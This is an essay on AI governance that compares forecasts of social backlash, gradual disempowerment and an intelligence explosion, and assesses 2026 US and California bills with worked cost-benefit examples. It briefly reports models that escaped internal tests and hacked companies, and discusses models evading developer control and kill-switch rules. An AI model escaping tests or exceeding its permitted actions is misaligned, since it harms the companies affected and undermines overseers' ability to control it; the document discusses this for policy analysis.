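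They concede that nobody yet has a workable plan. Restrictions on AI make a company or country less competitive, so many countries would have to adopt them together. Measurement is also at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even within military AI, gradual disempowerment still has no clear formal definition, and that people may not detect the loss of control until they have given up their authority. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, but admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever.

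Davidson would leave most of this work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and better AI to help solve it. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), objects that gradual accounts underestimate how strongly society would resist. Both points are reasonable while people still have the power to act. Workers can strike for a share of AI profits only while employers need them, so a permanent income from AI would be easier to win before automation is complete. Governments could start by giving every citizen a protected investment account that includes shares in AI companies and requiring a human chain of command for police and soldiers.

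## Society changing in anticipation of AI

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks people are more likely to fight over their influence than to let it slip away, as they mostly do in accounts of gradual disempowerment. He thinks the fight could start before very powerful AI exists. His August 2026 paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, separates two events that most writers treat as one: a technological singularity, which is the arrival of a particular kind of AI, and a social singularity, which is a break in the way society works that people bring about because they expect that AI to arrive.

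This account contradicts Order, because society changes before the machines do. A belief about the future causes the change, and the belief doesn't have to be true, so a country could go through a social singularity because people expect a technological one, even if it never happens.

### Three conditions

Jedlička defines a social singularity as "a social discontinuity generated by the anticipated or imagined approach of technological singularity". People act as if the great change had already begun, or as if nothing could stop it. Backlash, protest and slow regulation aren't enough. An event has to meet three conditions:

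- Anticipation: people are reacting to AI they expect, and not only to AI they already have.
- Discontinuity: social dynamics change sharply instead of continuing an existing trend.
- Redirection: the reaction is strong enough to change the course of AI's development, deployment or governance.

A sudden government ban on the largest training runs would meet all three conditions if ministers imposed it because they feared superintelligence. The same ban would lack anticipation if they imposed it to save electricity. A march by a million people against superintelligence would not involve redirection if every company carried on as before.

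Part of the idea appeared earlier in *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014), which argued that being on the "brink of Singularity" matters more than any speculation about the singularity itself. Jedlička adds that the social and technological singularities can each happen without the other. A social singularity might prevent the technological one, or people might ignore the warnings and get the technological one anyway.

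### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

The sociologist Robert Merton called a belief that makes itself come true a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank run. If a bank keeps 10% of its deposits in cash and customers try to withdraw 20% at once because they expect it to fail, the bank may well fail, even if its loans are sound.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose experts correctly warn of a 20% chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and governments respond with measures that cut the chance to 2%. The catastrophe then probably doesn't happen, and many people will conclude that the experts were wrong. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating what they expect both if people act and if they don't.

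Forecasts of a technological singularity could help cause one, if investors who believe them pay for the computers it needs, or help prevent one, if worried voters demand laws to stop it. People also act on beliefs about AI's present effects. Jedlička points out that whether the public blames AI for a company's layoffs matters more politically than whether AI caused them.

### From opinions to lasting change

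People's opinions about a technology change its course only if they organise around them. Marx predicted conflict between workers and capitalists, and Marxist movements then tried to bring it about, while their opponents organised against them. Jedlička imagines a similar division between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes would depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who would have lost work or autonomy. He expects today's threatened workers to be harder to ignore than earlier ones, because many are skilled professionals who can organise well. Hollywood writers, for example, struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

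Early decisions can become hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and once companies had laid thousands of miles of track, changing the width would have been extremely expensive. Early choices about AI, such as whether companies may release models for anyone to download, could likewise last for decades, even those that legislators make during a panic.

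Countries will also react differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's social protections may help it absorb job losses, while China's government can control both the use of AI and what people hear about it. In the United States, AI companies have considerable influence over lawmakers.

These differences limit what a reaction in one country can achieve. Suppose one country has 60% of the world's computing power and stops adding more, while everyone else doubles theirs every year. After three years, the world has 3.8 times as much as at the start. If the first country had kept doubling too, the world would have reached that level in slightly less than two years, so the halt delays it by only about a year.

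The remaining mechanism is psychological. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and drew comfort from them while their mothers were away. People who feel this way about an AI system may defend it politically. Others may feel that the same system limits their freedom and resist it, which psychologists call reactance. These responses are good reason to expect conflict over AI, but weak support for a social singularity, because both groups are reacting to AI they already live with.

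### Would society stay passive?

Jedlička's main criticism of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues is that their scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of itself. For example, job losses weaken voters, and weaker voters allow more job losses. The scenarios leave out balancing feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does. Jedlička thinks people would notice the changes and push back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

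One defence of the gradual accounts is that a scenario can be a warning about what happens if people do nothing. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxes, human oversight and limits on what AI may own, which would make little sense if they thought society couldn't respond. Jedlička accepts that both accounts discuss ways for governments to intervene, but finds almost nothing in them about organised conflict.

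Resistance may also fail. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that security forces equipped with AI could put down a revolt. The machine-breakers were also responding to machines that employers had already installed, so they are a precedent for backlash, but a poor one for reactions to technology that doesn't exist yet.

Resistance can also slow a process without stopping it. Suppose AI takes over 10% of people's remaining decisions every year. After 20 years, people make 12% of the decisions they used to. If resistance cuts the rate to 5%, the same decline takes 41 years. To stop the process, resistance would have to get stronger as people's influence fell.

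Jedlička expects grievances to grow as AI displaces more people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect people's power to act on those grievances to shrink. Both could be right. If so, resistance has a much better chance early, while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. A reaction in anticipation of AI would therefore come when it is most likely to succeed.

Jedlička is probably right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but he doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

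### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The clearest case of anticipation in 2026 began on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had over 115 million views and that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

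*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the argument was not new. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, about a nineteenth as many as Coxon's. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. This time, Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly backed Coxon, and politicians responded within days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

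One explanation is that the public was already hostile to the industry. Polls show that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, around the time of Sharma's resignation. The AI newsletter Interconnects similarly describes Coxon's resignation as a "fairly innocuous event" that came in a changed environment.

Lichtenberg also considers an information cascade, in which people copy one another instead of using their own judgement. Suppose each person judges a claim correctly 60% of the time and people announce their conclusions in turn. If the first two agree, everyone after them does better by copying them. But the first two have a 16% chance of both being wrong, in which case a million people could agree on a mistake. A cascade can also spread a true warning, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

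Earlier research makes the reaction to Coxon's post more surprising. The think tank CFG tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. DIZH, a Zurich research programme, describes experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Participants worried more about present harms than about extinction, even after reading dramatic warnings. Both studies came before the post, so opinion may have changed since. People may also have shared the post without caring enough to vote or protest because of it.

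### What happened to governance

Three weeks after the post, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

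The timing suggests that the public reaction helped, but the government was already intervening. The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* records that the US restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June and had lifted the restrictions by early July. In May, the center's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* linked Washington's growing interest in AI to the release of two models that raised cybersecurity concerns. In July, news broke that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Officials had plenty of existing dangers to react to, so it is hard to tell how much they were acting in anticipation of a singularity.

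Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A Republican and a Democratic senator were pressing for a vote on their own bill at the time (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By 4 December, none of the three serious bills on the most advanced AI had become law.

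The bills are still some evidence that lawmakers are anticipating advances in AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies one of them as the first to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. Such a law would respond to a forecast about AI research as well as to harm that has already happened.

### Data centres and the midterm elections

Voters had much more effect on data centres. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction, and only one town sided with the industry (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity (Hashim's *What the blue tsunami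 means for AI policy*, 2026).

Votes against data centers could redirect AI's deployment, but the voters' main motives were local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger about utility costs and pollution. In Texas, voters also objected to a tax break whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). A steelworks that raised electricity bills and got the same tax break might have met similar opposition. But *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure among voters' concerns, so fear of future AI may have played some part.

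AI's role in the congressional elections is less clear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited issues such as corruption and the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, 2026). The poll also covered concerns about electricity bills and extinction in the same question. Hashim judged that AI did not decide most people's votes.

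Campaign groups on both sides resemble the blocs that Jedlička expects. Tomorrow Together, which supports AI regulation, won all six races in which it spent money, while the industry's Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered. These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because six candidates who each already had an 80% chance of winning would all win about a quarter of the time.

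### How anticipation speeds AI up

Expectations about AI that frighten voters also attract investors. On 19 November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, a record, in a public share sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion. The day before, the organisers of a statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, warned about the risks the company was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, 2026). The investors and the signatories may have had similar expectations of how powerful AI would become. If the company spends the money on better models, later investors will have more reason to share those expectations.

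Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains that when company leaders describe AI as immensely powerful, even dangerous, they help their companies raise money but alarm consumers. In a March poll, only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Several chief executives privately feared a movement to ban AI by 2028.

Some critics think this talk also wins the industry lighter rules. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* gives the example of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In 2023 she repeated the warning about extinction and praised the companies' voluntary rules, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. That sequence doesn't show that the warning caused her later push, and similar warnings in the US in 2026 came before much stricter bills.

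Rivalry between states can make a forecast of an AI race come true. Suppose each of two countries values the outcome at 10 if both slow down, 8 if it races while the other slows down, 4 if both race, and 0 if it slows down while the other races. Slowing down is the better choice only if a country thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one in three. If both think the chance is 20%, both slow down. If both think it is 50%, both race. In both cases, each country's rival makes a choice that the country had thought at least as likely as the alternative. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes a similar dilemma among AI companies, which were going "full speed ahead" while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

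It is unclear whether speeding AI up counts as redirection under the definition of a social singularity. Jedlička writes that people may respond to an expected singularity by speeding AI up, constraining it or preventing it. If speeding it up counts, the investment boom might already qualify as a social singularity, even though more money mostly pushes AI further along its existing course. It seems better to require a change of course, because otherwise the term would cover any large reaction, whether it sped AI up or slowed it down.

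### An ordinary backlash and a possible early stage

By that standard, 2026 has not yet produced a social singularity.

| Event | Anticipation | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to Coxon's resignation | Strong | Little so far |
| Local votes on data centres | Weak, since most motives were local | Possibly large |
| Elections to Congress | Unclear | None yet |
| White House accord | Partial | Small, because it is voluntary |
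| Bills on advanced AI | Substantial | None unless one becomes law |

The data-centre votes could do the most to redirect AI, but they look like an ordinary backlash and have the least to do with an expected singularity. The response to Coxon and the bills is most closely tied to that expectation and could be the early stage of a social singularity, though it has had little effect. The two could combine if people who first opposed data centres over their household bills went on to support limits on AI itself. Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, has since found in a poll that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

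Several developments in 2027 would make a social singularity more likely:

- Congress passes binding limits on AI development, and supporters mainly cite systems that don't exist yet.
- A leading company delays a model it could have built, with no accident or shortage of chips to explain the delay.
- The US and China, which began a dialogue on AI in September, agree on limits that each can verify.

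It would count against the idea that society is changing in anticipation of AI if the bills failed, the auditors' findings changed nothing, and spending kept rising as planned. After the midterm elections, analysts still expected AI investment to stay strong in 2027, and President Trump can veto any bill (Revell, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, 2026). If local opposition to data centres disappeared once developers paid for their own power and gave up their tax breaks, voters were probably not worried about superintelligence.

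Jedlička thinks the mechanisms in this account could take decades and that nobody can predict their timing. That is reasonable, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a few years without such changes wouldn't refute it. The AI Futures Project's forecast gives a useful date for a test. If AI can replace the best human researchers by the end of 2027 and no government or company has changed course in anticipation, then AI will have advanced before society changed, contrary to the theory.

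### Risks of the reaction itself

A social singularity could do harm even if the fear behind it is justified. Jedlička lists several possible outcomes, including violent conflict, action against AI companies and researchers, and governments entrenching the existing order by suppressing unrest. He thinks redistribution and protected jobs could make such conflict less likely. Those measures would have to be in place before large job losses, while people are still arguing about forecasts.

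The reaction could also produce policies that don't make AI safer. A state ban on data centres may lower residents' electricity bills, but companies may build the same computers elsewhere. Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, asks whether Democrats can use their mandate without repeating their mistakes with social media. Legislators could reduce the danger of lock-in by drafting rules before the next surge of attention and setting them to expire on a fixed date unless Congress renews them.

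Public attention may also fade before anyone uses it. If people expect a catastrophe within months and none comes, they may ignore the next warning, even if it is better supported. Researchers who speak publicly could reduce this risk by giving a range of dates and saying in advance what evidence would change their minds.

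## Preparing without knowing which account is right

Governments, companies and voters have to decide what to do about AI before anyone knows which of these accounts is right, and the accounts sometimes support opposite policies. A limit on automated AI research could prevent a disaster if an intelligence explosion is close, but if AI is a normal technology, the same limit would delay useful products and make almost nobody safer.

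Evidence could settle much of the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

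Podcast guests are an unusual sample, but the finding is encouraging because people with different forecasts can still agree in advance on what to do if a particular forecast comes true. However, the evidence that a forecast is coming true may arrive too late to use.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that advanced AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They estimate how much research this would take using the growth model from Jones, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole:

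1. For technology to improve ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 = 10.
2. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of today's 4% to keep up the pace. Over ten years, that multiplies it by another 29.
3. In total, research effort has to grow about 620-fold.

Human research effort grows by only about 48% in a decade. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies could run about ten times as many copies of an equally able model on the same computers and had about 2.5 times as much computing power. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI research effort matches the human total. AI research effort would then grow about ten-million-fold over the next decade, enough to produce progress that would take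 more than 300 years at the current rate.

The conservative scenario assumes that the largest training runs stop growing and that AI does not start a feedback loop in software. A century of technological progress in a decade is therefore possible even if the Returns assumption is false.

The estimate's weak point is that it treats thinking as a full substitute for research, although much research consists of waiting for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments and reuse old data, and that average progress could reach a century's worth even if medicine barely advanced. This defends the average well but is less useful for planning, because a government needs to know which fields will speed up. A century of progress in mathematics would create different problems from a century of progress in weapons.

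They use "grand challenges" to mean developments that force people to make important, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorship by whoever controls superintelligence, the legal rights of digital minds, and claims to resources in space.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

Aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems better than people can now, so it may make sense to leave them until it exists. A problem can wait if it won't arise before then and no good opportunity to solve it will disappear in the meantime. The biology of ageing probably meets both conditions, since delay leads to more deaths but doesn't make a later cure harder to find.

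MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- The danger may come first. A model far below superintelligence might be enough to help someone build a biological weapon.
- Early decisions set precedents. If companies spend years treating digital minds purely as property, later lawmakers may find this hard to change.
- Some solutions take time however good the advice is. A new international inspection agency, for example, has to hire staff and win its members' trust.
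- People can agree more easily while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of building superintelligence first and taking most of the resources in the solar system. Both might prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss. Once one of them has a 95% chance of winning, it would give up much more by agreeing to half.

People can also act now to get AI's help sooner or share it more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, and spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no single group controls access.

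Leaving a problem to later AI assumes that superintelligent help will come soon enough and that people will be able to use it. If AI remains a normal technology, that help may not come for decades, and the postponed problems will still be there. If people gradually lose their influence, they may get excellent advice but have no power to act on it. The safest problems to postpone are those that would do little harm if the help never arrived.

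### The measures compared

The table rates six kinds of measure under each account. "High" means a measure addresses the main danger under that account or is central to its recommended path. The ratings are rough judgements, and they assume a government carries out each measure competently.

| Account | Limits on automated AI research | General resilience | Rules for many agents | Decision tools | Protection of human skill | Guarantees of human influence |
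|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion in one laboratory | High | Some | Low | Some | Low | Some |
| AI research speeds up without exploding | Some | High | Some | High | Some | Some |
| Accelerating economic growth | Low | Some | Some | Some | Low | High |
| AI as normal technology | Harmful | High | Some | Some | High | Some |
| Society of many minds | Low | High | High | Some | Some | High |
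| Smarter people first | High | Some | Low | Some | Some | Low |
| Better judgement first | Some | Some | Some | High | Some | Some |
| Eroding knowledge and skill | Some | Some | Low | Mixed | High | Some |
| Gradual disempowerment | Some | Low | Some | Some | Some | High |
| Social singularity | Some | Some | Low | Some | Low | High |

Resilience and guarantees of human influence each help in nine of the ten rows. The value of limits on automated research varies most across the rows, from most important measure to harmful.

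Laboratories would have the most to do in the first row, because they would have to restrict how their own models do AI research and let outsiders check. Citizens matter more in the last few rows, where they would have to practise some skills without AI and bargain for a share of the profits from AI while employers still need their labour. Governments have work in every row, from inspecting computers to changing the tax system.

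However, counting rows is a poor way to choose, because the accounts aren't equally likely, several can be true together, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction could be worth more than a complete solution to a less serious problem.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Kapoor and Narayanan object that drastic restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and deprive defenders of useful tools. If AI is a normal technology, the restrictions also have very little benefit. A less drastic option is to restrict what AI can do in the world without limiting its intelligence. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports this option with a simulation in which agents choose which hypotheses to test.

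A superintelligent agent in the simulation picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. An ordinary agent picks the best one 10% of the time. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time, so the superintelligent agent can make discoveries at most nine times as fast, however hard the problem is. Slow tests limit even a perfect agent, which took 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one where each test took 100 times as long. When Luuk added steps that needed authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital setting fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because waiting for permission took up a larger share of its time than of the ordinary agent's.

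This is a good argument for delays at dangerous steps, such as ordering synthetic DNA. They would be a small burden if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But the ninefold limit comes from the numbers Luuk chose. If the ordinary agent picked the best hypothesis only 1% of the time, the limit would be 90-fold. The simulation also doesn't let smarter agents invent faster tests. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital work. Most AI research is purely digital, so these delays would protect more against misuse than against an intelligence explosion.

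The opposite mistake is to wait for proof of danger. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares waiting to Congress's failure to regulate social media. That comparison understates the problem, because Congress can still regulate social media but might not get a second chance after a fast takeoff.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress shows how a rule can require evidence that comes too late. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The government probably could not block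 a model that was dangerous mainly because it sped up AI research.

A strict threshold protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which is valuable if most alarms are false. But *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

### An example with invented numbers

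The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are three possible futures. Without preparation, a fast takeoff causes 1,000 units of harm on average, a gradual loss of human influence causes 300, and AI as a normal technology causes 20.

A resilience programme costs 2 units. It prevents 5% of the loss in each of the first two futures and half of it in the third. Limits on automated AI research cost 30 units in delayed benefits. They prevent 30% of the loss from a fast takeoff, 10% of the loss from gradual disempowerment, and none of the harm from normal AI. The net benefits are as follows:

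| Measure | Fast takeoff | Gradual loss of influence | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | +48 | +13 | +8 |
| Limits | +270 | 0 | −30 |

Resilience is worthwhile in all three futures, so a government can choose it without knowing their probabilities. Whether limits are worthwhile depends on how likely a fast takeoff is. The next table shows the average benefit of each measure, with the chance of a gradual loss of influence held at 30%. The last column assumes that limits start too late to help in half of all fast takeoffs.

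| Chance of fast takeoff | Resilience | Limits that start in time | Limits that are late half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +11.5 | −6 | −13.5 |
| 10% | +13.5 | +9 | −6 |
| 20% | +17.5 | +39 | +9 |

If limits start in time, they are worthwhile when the chance of a fast takeoff is above 7% and better than resilience above about 12%. If they are late half the time, they are worthwhile only if that chance is at least 14%, and resilience is still better at 20%. A government that can adopt both measures should compare each one with doing nothing. The ranking matters when money or political attention is short.

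A third option is to wait for evidence, which makes less sense the more likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose a government imposes limits only after a reliable warning, so it never imposes them in the other two futures. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, waiting is better than acting now if the warning comes in time in more than a third of fast takeoffs. If the chance is 20%, the warning has to come in time in more than 72% of them.

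The size of the worst loss matters as much as its probability. If a fast takeoff would cause a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, limits are worthwhile even when its probability is only 0.7%. So people who think AI could kill everyone may support strict limits even if they consider a fast takeoff unlikely. But when the stakes are that high, any harm from the limits also matters much more. Limits that let a less careful developer take the lead could increase the loss from a fast takeoff.

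### The bills before Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three serious bills on advanced AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main requirement | Direct power over the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Yes |
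| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | No |

The SAFE AI Act fits the singularity model best, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. An intelligence explosion could happen with models that a company never releases. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight. These powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

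A limit on capability growth would be hard to enforce. METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the law had capped growth at 1.5 times that rate, a regulator couldn't have told whether Anthropic was complying. The draft also allows limits on inputs to development. Computing power would be one obvious choice, and it is easier to measure.

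The bigger problem is that most of the act would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the act became law in January 2027, most of it would start in July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers. If AI keeps improving at twice its old pace, it would improve as much in those 18 months as it used to in three years. The delay would matter much less if AI is a normal technology, and a regulator does need time to hire evaluators and write standards that work.

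A California bill would act sooner. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027 for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained a sufficiently large model. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

One limit would cap the share of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier research. The effect could be temporary. If a company had to cut this share from 60% to 30%, but its total computing power doubled every year, its research computing would return to the original amount after one year.

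The other limit would make a company wait for a fixed period after changing a model before using it to automate AI research. If each generation takes four months and the wait is two, every round takes six. The wait doesn't get shorter as AI improves, so generation time can't fall below it, and by Ord's theorem such a minimum rules out a vertical asymptote. The company could still improve the software around an unchanged model, but probably not for long.

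Smaller measures make sense under more of the accounts. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This should be a small burden if AI is a normal technology. It would help less against gradual disempowerment, because a country whose hospitals and banks depend on an AI system may not be able to turn it off without serious harm.

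OpenAI's June blueprint includes both government measurement of recursive self-improvement and a resilience strategy for computing, biodefence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Measurement is useful under almost every account, provided someone decides in advance how to respond to the results.

Congress could shorten the SAFE AI Act's delay by starting the simplest parts first. Requirements for incident reports and a working shutdown procedure don't need to wait 18 months for new standards. Limits on the pace of research could start early too, with a fixed expiry date in case the danger proves smaller than expected.

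### Measures that conflict

Some measures compete only for money and attention, as resilience and research limits do in the invented example. Others make each other less effective.

Spreading access to AI reduces the chance that one group takes control, but it makes limits harder to enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to have access to the best AI. An agreement to slow down is much easier to check across ten large data centres than across a thousand smaller ones. People who mainly fear an intelligence explosion therefore have reason to accept some concentration that people who mainly fear a human power grab would reject.

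AI in government creates another conflict. Good advisory systems could help ministers keep up with a fast takeoff. But a state that replaces most of its officials with AI loses one of its reasons to serve people, and its remaining staff may lose the skill to check the AI's advice. A government could reduce this conflict by using AI mainly for analysis while people keep control of the police, the army and the courts.

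Secrecy protects against misuse but slows learning. Luuk wants to keep dangerous knowledge away from AI agents, while the theory of knowledge collapse implies that people should publish more of what they learn. Both aims can be met if only a few specific things are kept secret, such as how to make a particular virus more deadly. A broad rule against publishing AI research would also hide the evidence outsiders need to tell which account is right.

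Human oversight can hinder defence. If evaluators must test every model before a company uses it internally, the company's security staff may have to wait for a tool that could find flaws before attackers do. A regulator could allow early use for narrow defensive work, as long as the company kept the model away from AI research.

National and state laws can conflict too. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft federal law that would override state rules on AI development for three years. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals if Congress adopted it as written. A single national rule is simpler for companies, but any mistake in it would affect every state.

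By December, none of the three serious bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This approach lets states try stricter rules, and Congress could copy those that work. It works less well if a federal rule turns out to be too strict, because states can't loosen it.
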